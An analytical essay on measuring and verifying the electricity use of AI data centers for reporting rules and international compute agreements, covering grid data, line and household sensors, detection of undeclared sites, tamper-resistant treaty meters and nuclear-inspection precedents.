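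AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reported that President Trump signed a law on energy permitting on December 3. The law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, directs EIA to revise Form 861 so that its regular statistics include computing loads, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). If EIA gives data centers their own customer class, utilities could report the energy they sold to data centers each year. This would be measured consumption, but only as a total for each utility and state.

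### Reporting bills

State legislatures have concentrated on water. Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) lists bills as of March 15. California's AB 2619 would require data center owners to give their water supplier, under penalty of perjury, an estimate of their water use on the peak day, in the peak month and in an average year. Colorado's SB 26-102 would require operators to report the previous year's water use, including peak daily demand, by June 30, 2028 and every year after that. Both were still proposals at that date.

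ERCOT's audit brings Texas closest to a working requirement for individual facilities. The draft standard agreement under Senate Bill 6 would add regular data on energy use, but the commission hasn't adopted it.

A federal bill, H.R. 9183, would require AI data centers above 50 MW to report their environmental impact each year to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency would publish the reports but leave out confidential commercial information, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Companies could argue that their power use is confidential. The bill may have a better chance of a hearing once Democrats take control of the House in January.

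### Whether the sources agree at Abilene

Little metered data is public, so the best available check is to compare several estimates for one site. Epoch AI compared estimates from six sources for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI. Some were direct reports of capacity, and others came from Epoch AI's own models of cooling equipment and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure.

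The highest estimate is 37 percent above the lowest. At 55,000 H100s per 100 MW of capacity, the range would be 76,000 to 105,000 chips in a single building. Abilene uses newer chips, so this only illustrates the size of the uncertainty. With estimates this close, a verifier could spot a building twice its declared size, but not one 20 percent larger than declared.

The six estimates are probably less independent than they look, because engineers size substations and cooling equipment for the same design load, and the developer's published capacity probably comes from that design too. None of the six measures how much electricity the building uses. If its servers averaged 76 percent of their rated power, the highest average Newkirk and colleagues found, and cooling power fell in proportion, a 147 MW building would draw about 112 MW.

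Abilene also has more sources to compare than most sites do. Its cooling equipment, substations and gas turbines are visible from above, and its developer published figures on power and chips.

### How accurate and complete the estimates are

Epoch AI's cooling model starts from the manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products. The specifications relate a unit's capacity to features that satellites can see, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's footprint. An analyst identifies the type of equipment in an image, counts the units and applies a formula:

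IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than IT equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. Based on specifications, a cooling unit's true capacity could be from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, the model's estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had another reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's estimate was 77 to 118 percent of that value.

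These results probably overstate the model's accuracy a little. The errors were larger before Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so it might do worse at new sites. Epoch AI's usual margin is a factor of 1.4, which gives a range of 71 to 140 MW for an IT power estimate of 100 MW. About one site in five would fall outside its range.

Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, so their model first estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside but can each house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips.

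According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number, type or power consumption of chips. Epoch AI's record is a fairly good counterargument on capacity. But Epoch AI often has to infer chip types, and cooling equipment doesn't show how heavily the chips are used, so Heim and Pilz still have a point about power consumption.

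When Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the database in November 2025, the database covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By December 3, 2026, the share had reached 46 percent. Epoch AI calculates the share by dividing the capacity in the database by a world total from its chip sales data, so errors in either figure affect the result. The low end of Epoch AI's interval is 30 percent, which would leave 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity outside the database.

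Some of the missing capacity is probably in sites below 100 MW, which attract less news coverage and are harder to find in satellite images. Most sites in the database are in the United States. Rules on publishing permits vary even more between countries than within the United States, so some estimates for sites abroad must rely mainly on images and company statements.

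## Transmission data and sensors outside the site

Filings mostly show how much power a data center could draw. Grid operators know its actual draw because they have to measure the network constantly to keep supply and demand matched. They publish very little of this data, so energy traders who want it buy readings from sensors outside the data center's fence.

### What a grid operator measures

A data center that draws 100 MW usually takes its power from high-voltage lines through a substation, which steps the voltage down. Instruments there measure the voltage and current on each line, and the operator's control system collects the readings every few seconds. The site's draw is the sum of the power on the lines that feed it.

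Software compares readings across the network. The power flowing into a substation must equal the power flowing out, apart from small losses, so a false reading at one substation conflicts with the readings at its neighbors. A company would find it hard to evade this check, but a grid operator could alter all the readings.

Many substations also have phasor measurement units (PMUs), which typically record voltage and current 30 or 60 times a second and stamp each reading with satellite time. Data Society (2026), a data science company, found more than 1,000 moments of unusually high current in PMU records from 33 Dominion Energy transmission lines, covering 2019 through 2025. This shows that a utility can hold years of readings for individual lines, though the project was unrelated to finding data centers.

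Fault recorders sample even faster. *Reliability Standard PRC-002-2*, an older rule from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires at least 16 samples per cycle, which is 960 a second on a 60-hertz grid. But a recorder only saves data when a disturbance triggers it, and the required record can be as short as half a second, so it can't be used to measure a site's consumption over a month.

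AI training makes power draw swing quickly, because thousands of chips compute and exchange data in step. *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers* (Jenkins, 2026), a U.S. Department of Energy post, reports that phasor measurement units (PMUs) detect the slow swings well but miss or distort the fast ones. Recorders that stream the full electrical waveform catch both, but they produce far more data to send and store. The technical report behind the post, from the industry group NASPI, attributes the problem to the filtering that PMUs apply before they report a reading. These limits matter little for a cap on megawatts, since a reading every few seconds is enough to calculate an hourly average.

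When a data center's power draw suddenly falls, its chips may have slowed down, or the site may have switched to batteries and generators while the chips kept working. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Albustami, Taha et al., 2026) shows that these cases can look identical from the grid. In the paper's simplest model, a site with 80 percent of its equipment connected and running at full demand produces the same voltage and current as a fully connected site running at 80 percent.

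The first moments after the drop sometimes help distinguish a disconnection from a cut in computing, because a disconnection can remove current faster. Reactive current, which flows back and forth without delivering net energy, sometimes helps too. In the models Albustami and colleagues tested, it made up more than 99 percent of the remaining current after a complete disconnection, compared with 28 to 45 percent after a cut in computing. After partial disconnections it made up 14 or 40 percent, which doesn't separate them from cuts in computing. The researchers therefore want data on the computing load as well, which operators don't normally get.

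So an inspector can't take a fall in a site's grid power as proof that it has stopped training. More site-level data may become available, though. NERC has called on transmission owners to install disturbance recorders at large computing facilities, and in July 2026 FERC told NERC to file reliability standards for such loads by December 31.

### What operators publish

About 60 organizations, called balancing authorities, match electricity supply and demand across the mainland United States. EIA collects hourly data on their demand, generation and exchanges with neighbors, and publishes it with little delay. For the largest authorities, it also breaks demand down by subregion, such as the utility zones in PJM.

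These figures are recent enough to give early warning, but they cover too much territory. A 100 MW data center is about 0.12 percent of ERCOT's record peak of 85.5 GW, which is less than the change in Texas demand from a slightly hotter afternoon. As with annual sales, a new data center is easier to detect in a small area. The public utility in Grant County, Washington, is its own balancing authority and serves a cluster of data centers, so a new 100 MW campus there should be visible in the hourly total.

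FERC's Form 714 is slower and better suited to studying past demand. Balancing authorities and larger utility planning areas file it once a year, with demand for every hour of the previous year. Homes and offices use less power at night and a data center doesn't, so steady growth in the lowest overnight demand is a better clue to data center load than growth in the peak, though it could also come from a new factory.

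Market operators release some more detailed data after a delay, so that competitors can't use it to coordinate bids. ERCOT publishes offers and output for individual power plants after 60 days. The files also include loads that sell services to the grid by offering to cut their consumption. Cryptocurrency mines often do this, but AI companies have less reason to idle their expensive chips, so most AI data centers are probably absent from the files.

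The most detailed federal data are the network models that transmission owners give FERC each year on Form 715. They include the expected load at individual substations, but these are planning figures for particular hours, not meter readings. FERC classes the models as critical energy infrastructure information, which a 2015 law exempts from public-records requests. Applicants must identify themselves, explain why they need the data and sign a nondisclosure agreement. A foreign government is unlikely to get the models without American help.

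So none of the regular federal publications gives the hourly draw of a named data center.

### Sensors near transmission lines

The current in a power line creates a magnetic field that rises and falls with it, and a sensor on the ground can measure this field without touching the line. A 230-kilovolt line carrying 100 MW has a current of about 250 amperes. The fields of its three conductors partly cancel, so the total field weakens roughly with the square of the distance. If the conductors are 6 meters apart, the field is about 0.6 microtesla at 30 meters and 0.06 microtesla at 90 meters. The sensor therefore has to be close to the line and calibrated for the height and spacing of the wires, which sag as they warm up.

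Energy traders have bought this kind of data for years. WatersTechnology's *Genscape Brings Power Supply Monitoring Data to UK Market* describes an early service that covered 14 transmission lines in Greater London and across the Scottish border. Wood Mackenzie's *Trading Analytics* now sells readings from electromagnetic sensors at power lines. The company reports having more than 1,300 of these sensors in Europe, covering over 270 transmission lines.

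In the United States, Yes Energy's *60-Second Power Grid Monitoring Technology for Better Decisions* (2026) describes magnetic sensors that measure the size and direction of power flow, with updates as often as every 60 seconds. The company began selling readings for large loads, including data centers and cryptocurrency mines, in 2025. In the product announcement, *From Data Centers to Crypto Facilities*, Bennitt (2025) notes that such data are hard to find and in some markets unavailable. The company monitors about 70 percent of the facilities that customers request.

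Yes Energy calls its data highly reliable but gives no error margin or maximum distance. It acknowledges that line outages and shifting flows can create small imbalances, which it corrects through continuous calibration. A vendor can check its power plant readings against figures that grid operators publish later, such as ERCOT's 60-day files. Most data centers have no published figure to check against, so errors in their readings would be harder to find.

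The layout of the lines also affects the accuracy of the estimate. Suppose a line brings 500 MW to a substation, the data center takes 100 MW and the other 400 MW continues to the next town. With a 3 percent error in each line reading, the estimate for the data center would be off by about 19 MW, or 19 percent. If the data center were at the end of its own line, the estimate would be off by only 3 MW. Some sites also have two or more supply lines, and missing one could leave half the load out of the estimate.

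Sensors near power lines could provide an inexpensive independent check on what the operator of a declared site reports, if the country allows them. They are a poor way to search for undeclared sites, because someone has to choose which lines to monitor, and customers ask for facilities they already know about. A government could also refuse access to the land or remove the sensors.

### Sensors in homes

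Ting Labs sells plug-in sensors that monitor the electricity supply in houses. On the morning of July 22, 2026, its 1.4 million sensors picked up a disturbance that began in northern Virginia and reached as far as Chicago, Reuters reported that day (McLaughlin, 2026, *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*). A transmission line had failed, and a group of data centers had switched to backup power almost at once.

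The sensors recorded voltage falling and then rising, with the large swings mostly confined to northern Virginia and Maryland. Frequency, which is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, rose across the whole eastern network because power plants were suddenly producing more than customers used. *Three Points on One Interconnection*, a blog post by kilovar1959, compares readings from amateurs' home monitors in Virginia and Ohio, and the Virginia trace shows frequency climbing to almost 60.1 hertz.

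Frequency helps to estimate the size of a sudden change but not its location, while voltage gives a rough location but not a size in megawatts. Ting Labs, the sensor company, put the lost load at about 3 GW, 21 percent below PJM's figure of 3.8 GW, which was the largest such loss in PJM's history (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). Ting Labs doesn't explain how it reached its figure, and it took the cause of the event from public reports. NERC, which can ask utilities for their records, was able to attribute a July 2024 drop of about 1,500 MW in Virginia entirely to data centers, according to *Steady-State Equivalent Circuit Model for Data Center Loads* (2026).

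A data center that runs steadily causes no event of this kind, but it may still affect the shape of the electrical wave. Electronic power supplies draw current unevenly, which adds distortions called harmonics, and household sensors can register these continuously. Data Center Dynamics' *AI data centers causing distortions in US power grid* describes a Bloomberg analysis of data from about a million Ting sensors, made by Whisker Labs. More than half of the homes with the worst distortion were within 20 miles of significant data center activity.

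Using the same data, CleanTechnica reports that 1.7 percent of sensors in the average county had at least one monthly reading above 8 percent distortion, the threshold for bad harmonics. The share was four times higher in Loudoun County, the center of Virginia's data center industry.

Utilities disputed the findings. Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), which serves Chicago, objected that the devices sit inside homes and don't directly measure harmonics on the grid. It said its own equipment contradicted the results but declined to give Bloomberg the data. Heise online's *AI energy hunger* reports that grid operators and other suppliers also said their readings met industry standards. The dispute has continued in Illinois. Energy Central's *Illinois ComEd customers may be paying for electrical waste* says that Whisker Labs reported distorted power in 40 percent of homes in one survey area and that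 ComEd called Whisker Labs' metrics unsubstantiated.

ComEd's objection has some merit, since appliances in a house can distort the reading at its own outlets. Appliances alone wouldn't explain why Loudoun is so far above the average county, but other sources of harmonics might, because data centers cluster near cities, which have many such sources. The utilities could help settle the question by releasing their measurements.

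Even if Whisker Labs is right, the result is of little use to an inspector. About 93 percent of Loudoun's sensors recorded nothing above the threshold, and a circle with a 20-mile radius covers about 1,260 square miles, more than twice the area of the county. Nobody has shown how to convert household harmonics into megawatts.

### Energy monitoring without consent

Wasil and colleagues divide energy monitoring into passive and active forms. Passive monitoring relies on grid data that a government obtains through espionage, for instance from a utility's control system. Active monitoring means placing devices that measure the grid, which would include the magnetic sensors that traders use. Passive monitoring could cover a whole country, but the data would be only as reliable as the utility's records. Active monitoring doesn't depend on those records, but it covers only the lines where someone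 has managed to install a device.

Wasil and colleagues argue that checking official figures against energy use could expose data centers. As a precedent, they point to economists who compared China's official growth figures with its energy use and suggested, where the two diverged, that the growth figures were exaggerated.

The precedent gives limited support for detecting a single data center, because the economists compared two national totals and were looking for a large discrepancy. Their result was still open to argument, since an economy that shifts from steel to services can grow without using much more electricity. A hidden data center would be a tiny discrepancy. The United States loses around 5 percent of its electricity, or roughly 200 TWh a year, in transmission and distribution. That is more than 200 times what a 100 MW site uses in a year at full power.

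The principle works better on a small area. If an inspector had the reading for one substation and the bills of every customer it serves, a 100 MW gap between them would be obvious. Getting both without the host country's consent would take a deep intrusion into its grid operator.

Two sites that jointly train one model might also be detectable, since their power use would rise and fall at the same times. *Real-Time Edge-based Detection of Correlated AI Data-Center Load Episodes* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for this pattern, designed to help keep the grid stable. In a simulated network with three data centers of 200 to 250 MW, it correctly classified whether the loads were moving together 77 percent of the time using 60 seconds of data, compared with 67 percent for always guessing the more common answer. Longer observation should improve this, but the test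 used modeled loads at known locations, and a state could disguise the pattern with batteries.

### Searching for undeclared sites

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a hidden facility can get before each detection method fails. For power, it assumes that someone searches utility records for the typical data center pattern, a high load that barely changes between day and night. It considers three facility sizes, using about 1 kW per H100-equivalent.

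| Facility draw | H100-equivalents | Data centers at least this large, worldwide | Ordinary loads with a similar pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 MW | 10,000 | 335 to 1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and campuses |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges |
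| 100 kW | 100 | 10,000 to 30,000 | Millions of mid-size businesses in the United States alone |

The data center counts come from a 2023 estimate that probably missed many company-owned and Chinese sites. The range for 1 MW is only inferred from the figures for the other two sizes.

At 10 MW, a utility can easily see the load but can't tell from its size whether AI chips are behind it. Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest alternative to rule out, since they are also buildings full of computers that run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an EIA count published in 2024 of 137 mining sites in the United States, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW and individual sites of up to 500 MW. At 1 MW, the possible sources include many ordinary buildings, and at 100 kW, searching by load is hopeless.

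The figure of 1 kW per chip is rough. A site with 10,000 actual H100s would need about 18 MW, while 10,000 H100-equivalents in Google's newest Omaha building would need only about 8.5 MW, so an older cluster is easier to spot.

Their test may also overstate the problem of look-alikes at 10 MW, because it considers only the size and steadiness of a load. A training cluster's power draw can swing many times a minute, unlike a cold store's, and Chaudhary and colleagues mention a 14.7-hertz grid oscillation that engineers traced to a single data center. Mines in Texas often shut down when power is expensive, while AI sites mostly keep running. Fast measurements and a year of history could therefore narrow the list of possible AI sites. Someone who knew about the test could imitate a mine, but would have to leave chips idle.

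All of this requires the utility's help, because only the utility has readings for every customer. That is a modest obstacle for a government checking companies on its own territory. The utility already knows the name and stated business of each 10 MW customer, and officials could visit the doubtful ones. When one government is checking another, the need for the utility's help nearly rules the method out if the other state controls the utility. Even with that help, the records wouldn't show a hidden site that generates its own power, a case covered in a later section.

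Koopmanschap and Barten see power monitoring mainly as a complement to satellite images. They cite an image classifier that found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, though four sites are too few to say much about small ones. Power data can flag a building that looks ordinary from above but draws far too much power, and images can show suspicious cooling equipment at a customer with an ordinary load. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two methods as independent. That seems right for a site that nobody has tried to hide, but a data center inside a steelworks could evade both.

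They judge that open sources can mostly find facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is concealing them. They can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Intelligence agencies may do better. Tracking new chips through the supply chain, as Scher and Thiergart recommend, would make the search far more manageable, because inspectors would need to look for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began.

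## Meters installed under an agreement

A foreign inspector can rarely count on the utility's help. At a declared site, an agreement could instead provide for a treaty meter, which both sides help choose and install and the inspecting side trusts. A treaty meter needs the host's permission, unlike the energy monitoring that Wasil and colleagues describe, so it belongs with inspections among the methods they call access-dependent.

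As of late 2026, no government seems to have publicly proposed or accepted treaty meters for data centers. The proposals come from researchers, who have written much more about monitoring chips than about monitoring electricity.

### What researchers propose

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep them in declared facilities, and each country would update its register of those chips at least every 90 days. The researchers acknowledge that the political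 will for it doesn't exist.

Under the draft's Article VII, countries accept continuous on-site checks of how much the chips are used. The article lists methods, including inspectors, cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and leaves the choice to a technical body. It doesn't specify where to measure the power, how accurately, or who would own the meter. The notes on the article compare such measurements to a 1987 missile treaty under which inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving former missile factories but couldn't enter the factories. Scher and colleagues expect outside power readings to provide "some clues", and would also want cameras, inspectors or mechanisms built into the chips.

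Scher and Thiergart describe a method called power accounting, in which inspectors calculate how much power the declared chips should draw and compare that with the actual draw. They warn that this is difficult where a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other computers. At Google's Omaha site, for instance, the third building has almost three times the computing capacity of the first on the same IT power, so Google could move work from the first to the third without changing the campus's total draw.

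An agreement would also need to specify which equipment counts toward a site's power use. Scher and Thiergart put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, which matches the rated power of the servers alone. With switches, and with cooling at a PUE of 1.25, the same chips would need about 180 MW. If one side declared the first figure and the other measured the second, an honest site would appear to be hiding 28,000 chips.

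The most detailed proposal comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that had not been through formal peer review. They describe six largely independent layers of verification. The third uses sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, and works in four steps:

1. The host declares the work its chips have done.
2. The inspecting side reruns random pieces of that work on computers it trusts, to check the declaration.
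3. Meters show how many hours the chips were active.
4. The inspecting side calculates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken, and asks about the rest.

For the fourth step, one of their options uses this formula:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (a chip's peak operations per hour × utilization)

Utilization here means the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful operations. Suppose 10,000 H100s are active for 30 days, for a total of 7.2 million chip-hours, and the host declares one training run of 10^25 operations. At 50 percent utilization, that run uses about 2.8 million chip-hours, leaving 4.4 million unexplained.

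The inspecting side has to assume high utilization, because otherwise a host could use its chips more efficiently than assumed and hide the extra computation. But if an honest host achieved only 30 percent utilization, the run would have taken 4.7 million chip-hours, and 1.9 million of them would look suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest using utilization rates that sites have achieved in practice, or helping hosts become more efficient. The next section covers their other two options, which infer the number of operations or the type of work from the readings.

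To count active hours, Baker and colleagues would put meters on the power distribution units that feed each server. A meter on every rack would be cheaper but less precise. Metering individual chips might require a new server design, with a device between each chip and its power supply. They write that a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data center.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, mentions electric power as one of several data streams that inspectors could compare. Its account of tampering is more useful here. It distinguishes tamper-resistant devices, which are hard to modify, from tamper-evident ones, on which modification is infeasible to hide. Both properties are very difficult to achieve against a state willing to spend enough time and money.

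Baker and colleagues specify meters inside the building, and the other three works only mention measuring power. None of the four specifies a meter at the substation. A substation meter would be simpler than most of what they discuss, and utilities have long experience with the basic equipment.

### How a substation meter would work

A campus drawing 1 GW from 345-kilovolt lines takes about 1,700 amperes in each phase, usually spread over several lines. No meter can handle that voltage and current directly, so a current transformer, a ring around each conductor, produces a small current in a fixed proportion to the large one, such as 1 ampere for every 2,000. A voltage transformer reduces the voltage in a fixed proportion too. The meter multiplies the two signals many times per cycle, averages the result and adds up the phases. The power the site takes from the grid is the total for all the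 lines, minus any power that continues to other customers.

Inspectors have to know that they have found every power line. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and comparing the meter readings with the site's cooling and electrical equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visits nuclear facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms or piping, and inspectors could trace a data center's cables in the same way. Power plants on the site would need their own meters, as a later section explains.

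Neither side will trust a meter that the other built in private. Baker and colleagues recommend one simple, open design for all parties, developed jointly if possible. The host could scan the devices and take apart a random sample to check that they contain nothing extra. Inspectors could also sample at random, for instance by picking two of ten identical meters to install and two more to take home and dismantle.

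Harack and colleagues explain that the design's simplicity matters because nobody knows how to inspect an advanced chip completely without destroying it, or how to prove that two such chips are identical. Simple chips with larger features are much easier to check, and a meter could rely on them because calculating power takes very little computing.

Before installation, laboratories from both countries would calibrate the meter and its transformers against their own reference instruments. After that, inspectors would mostly compare the installed equipment with a second set, because removing a transformer for recalibration means shutting down the high-voltage line.

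Seals would cover the meter's enclosure, the transformer terminals and the cable between them. The cable matters as much as the meter because even an accurate meter will give a false reading if the signal it receives is false. Cameras could watch the equipment between inspections.

The meter would also sign each reading with a secret digital key. Anyone with the matching public key could then check which device produced the reading and whether someone had altered it, and numbering the readings would expose deletions. The secret key is the weak point. One security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken the protections of key-storing devices whenever they got hold of one. Baker and colleagues also cite a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020.

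The best protection against these weaknesses is for each side to own a meter on every line, fed by its own transformers, so that a single altered transformer couldn't distort both readings. If each set is accurate to about 0.35 percent, the two should normally agree to within about 0.5 percent, or 5 MW at a 1 GW site. A larger gap would be a reason for both sides to check their equipment.

The inspecting side could receive the readings remotely or collect them on site. Baker and colleagues favor the IAEA practice of having inspectors check the logs in the facility, under the owner's supervision. A device with no internet connection can't easily leak data, and nobody can send commands to many such devices at once. But collecting readings on site delays any warning until the next visit. A hybrid of the two methods could work well here because there is so little data. Hourly readings for a year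 come to 8,760 numbers, and the host could read every one before sending it.

An agreement would also need rules for outages. If the site loses grid power, both meters should record zero voltage. If one meter fails, the other would still provide a record. Harack and colleagues note that AI chips often fail for ordinary reasons, so losing contact with a chip is poor evidence of tampering. The same would be true of a single meter. If both meters stop reporting while the site is still running, inspectors would need to get there quickly. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any declared site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

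The agreement could treat hours missing from a meter's record as hours at full capacity. One gigawatt can power 550,000 H100s. Assuming 50 percent utilization, those chips could perform the operations of about 47 training runs at the draft treaty's limit in a day.

### The error budget for a 1 GW site

For their largest customers, utilities commonly use meters accurate to 0.2 percent, which is 2 MW at a 1 GW site. An H100 needs about 1.45 kW of IT power, so 2 MW could run about 1,400 of them, or 1,100 with cooling included. The meter's two transformers add their own errors. If each is also accurate to 0.2 percent and the three errors are independent, the combined error is about 0.35 percent.

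Converting the reading into IT power adds much more uncertainty than meter error does. For 1,000 MW of facility power, IT power is 833 MW at a PUE of 1.20 and 800 MW at a PUE of 1.25. The 33 MW difference is enough to power about 23,000 H100s and is roughly 16 times a meter error of 2 MW.

| Source of uncertainty | Size | H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meter alone, 0.2% | 2 MW of facility power | 1,100–1,400 |
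| Meter and transformers, 0.35% | 3.5 MW of facility power | 1,900–2,400 |
| PUE of 1.20 or 1.25 | 33 MW of IT power | 23,000 |
| One missed 100 MW line | 100 MW of facility power | 55,000 |
| Servers drawing 76% or 100% of their rating | Same reading either way | 170,000 |

A more accurate meter would therefore barely improve the count. Money would be better spent on checking for missing lines and measuring the IT power separately. A second set of meters behind the cooling equipment, accurate to 0.35 percent, would cut the uncertainty that comes from the PUE to about 1,900 H100s. But these meters would sit inside the building, and a campus with many buildings would need a lot of them.

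No power meter can remove the last source of uncertainty, so inspectors would still have to count the chips or inspect a sample of the servers.

The meter also can't enforce a limit on individual training runs. At 50 percent utilization, 550,000 H100s would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about half an hour. A run of that size uses roughly 500 MWh, about 2 percent of the site's daily consumption, and the host could easily present it as permitted work.

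The meter is most useful at a site that should be off. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, chips must be powered off if inspectors can't verify their use well enough. Scher and Thiergart suggest confirming a shutdown by checking the site's power draw and accounting for its on-site generation. At a running 1 GW site, 5,000 extra H100s would add about 9 MW, or 0.9 percent, which a change in the weather could hide. If the site were drawing only 5 MW for lighting, pumps and other basic services, the same chips would nearly triple the reading, to about 14 MW. Metering transformers have larger percentage errors at such low currents, but even a 1 percent error would be only 0.14 MW.

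### Precedents from nuclear inspections

States agree not to make undeclared plutonium, and the IAEA already uses a research reactor's power as a proxy for how much the reactor makes. Designs suited to making plutonium produce very roughly a gram per day for each megawatt of heat. At 25 MW, that's about 8 kg in 320 days, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a nuclear weapon. A reactor running above its declared power could make more plutonium than expected.

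To monitor this, the IAEA measures the flow and temperature of the cooling water. The calculation is simple:

heat = mass flow × heat capacity of water × temperature rise

For example, 300 kg of water per second that warms by 20°C carries away about 25 MW of heat. Sensors attached to the outside of the pipes can measure both the flow and the temperature change, so the device doesn't have to touch the fuel or the reactor core. The same method would provide an independent check on the electricity meter at a liquid-cooled data center.

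Outsiders can't easily judge how well these monitors have worked because the IAEA keeps facility results confidential. The readings don't show where the plutonium went, so inspectors still have to count fuel and use cameras and seals.

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, which capped uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent, provides a more public test. In January 2016, the IAEA began measuring the enrichment of the gas in the pipes at the Natanz plant with an online monitor that combined radiation, pressure and temperature readings. Inspectors had previously relied on samples that laboratories could take weeks to analyze. When Iran announced in July 2019 that it would exceed the cap, the IAEA confirmed the breach within about a day.

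Iran stopped applying the deal's extra monitoring measures in February 2021. The equipment continued recording for a time, but Iran kept the data and never gave the IAEA access to it. In June 2022, Iran had the enrichment monitor disconnected and 27 cameras removed.

The equipment seems to have worked as designed, and the monitoring failed because the host withdrew its cooperation. This is a strong argument against storing meter readings only on site, as Baker and colleagues propose. If the meters transmitted readings regularly, the inspecting side would at least have the data up to the day the host cut the connection. Disconnecting a meter would also warn the inspecting side, although at a 1 GW site that side may not have much time to react.

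Metering substations would also take far fewer devices than monitoring every AI chip. Baker and colleagues think that claims with small margins of error may need a sensor or network monitor for every chip, which means making and installing millions of devices. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. If each had four supply lines and two meters per line, together they would need roughly 2,700 to 10,600 meters, and many of those sites have no large AI clusters. For comparison, Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals worldwide.

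Even a good network of instruments wouldn't catch every violation. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

### Electricity theft by cryptocurrency miners

Some utility customers already want their electricity use to look smaller than it is. Malaysia's energy ministry said in November 2025 that illegal cryptocurrency mining at around 13,800 premises had cost the state utility, Tenaga Nasional, about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion) since 2020. That averages about $80,000 per site, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would buy 800 MWh, or a steady 90 kW for a year.

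These figures don't give a detection rate, because the utility can count only the sites it found. The losses show that thousands of customers can evade ordinary metering for a while. But a typical case drew less than 0.01% of a 1 GW load, and the utility had millions of customers to monitor. A treaty meter would have a duplicate beside it, and inspectors would look at every reading. But a state would have far better resources for evasion than a miner. I therefore wouldn't treat the Malaysian experience as evidence for or against a meter at a large declared site.

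### What the host would object to

Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which the openness a state needs to prove compliance is believed to make it less secure. The host of a treaty meter could raise three main objections.

A company might say that its power use is a commercial secret, because a rival could use the data to estimate how busy the company's chips are, when it expands and perhaps when it starts a large training run. This is the weakest of the three objections. The utility already has the data, and outsiders already estimate the capacity of large sites from satellite images. Scher and colleagues also consider electricity data less sensitive than most other intelligence, and so easier to share.

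The grid operator might object to foreign equipment at a major substation. The readings would show how much load would disappear if the substation failed, which would be useful to a saboteur. The equipment could also hide a way to cause damage. The host could reduce the risk of damage by installing the current and voltage transformers itself while inspectors watch. These transformers only produce a scaled-down copy of the line's current and voltage, and the meter needs no connection to the switches or to the operator's control system. The agreement could keep the readings from the public, as the United States does with its detailed network models.

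The third objection is espionage. A hidden sensor could record much more than power, and very frequent power readings could reveal something about the work the chips are doing. The jointly vetted design would address the risk of a hidden sensor, and reporting hourly averages would remove most of that detail from the readings.

The inspecting side loses little information if the meter reports coarser data. If the meter rounded its readings to the nearest 20 MW, each reading could mean any draw within a 20 MW range, which is the draw of 11,000 H100s. That is about half the uncertainty that already comes from the PUE. A daily average hides peaks, since a site that runs at 1,000 MW for half the day and sits idle for the other half averages 500 MW. The meter could also report the draw in each day's highest hour.

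Delaying the data is also reasonable when the rule is a cap on capacity, because installing tens of thousands of chips takes time. A 30-day delay would fit easily within the draft treaty's 90-day updates. It would be far too long for verifying a shutdown, so the agreement could require immediate reporting while a site is supposed to be off.

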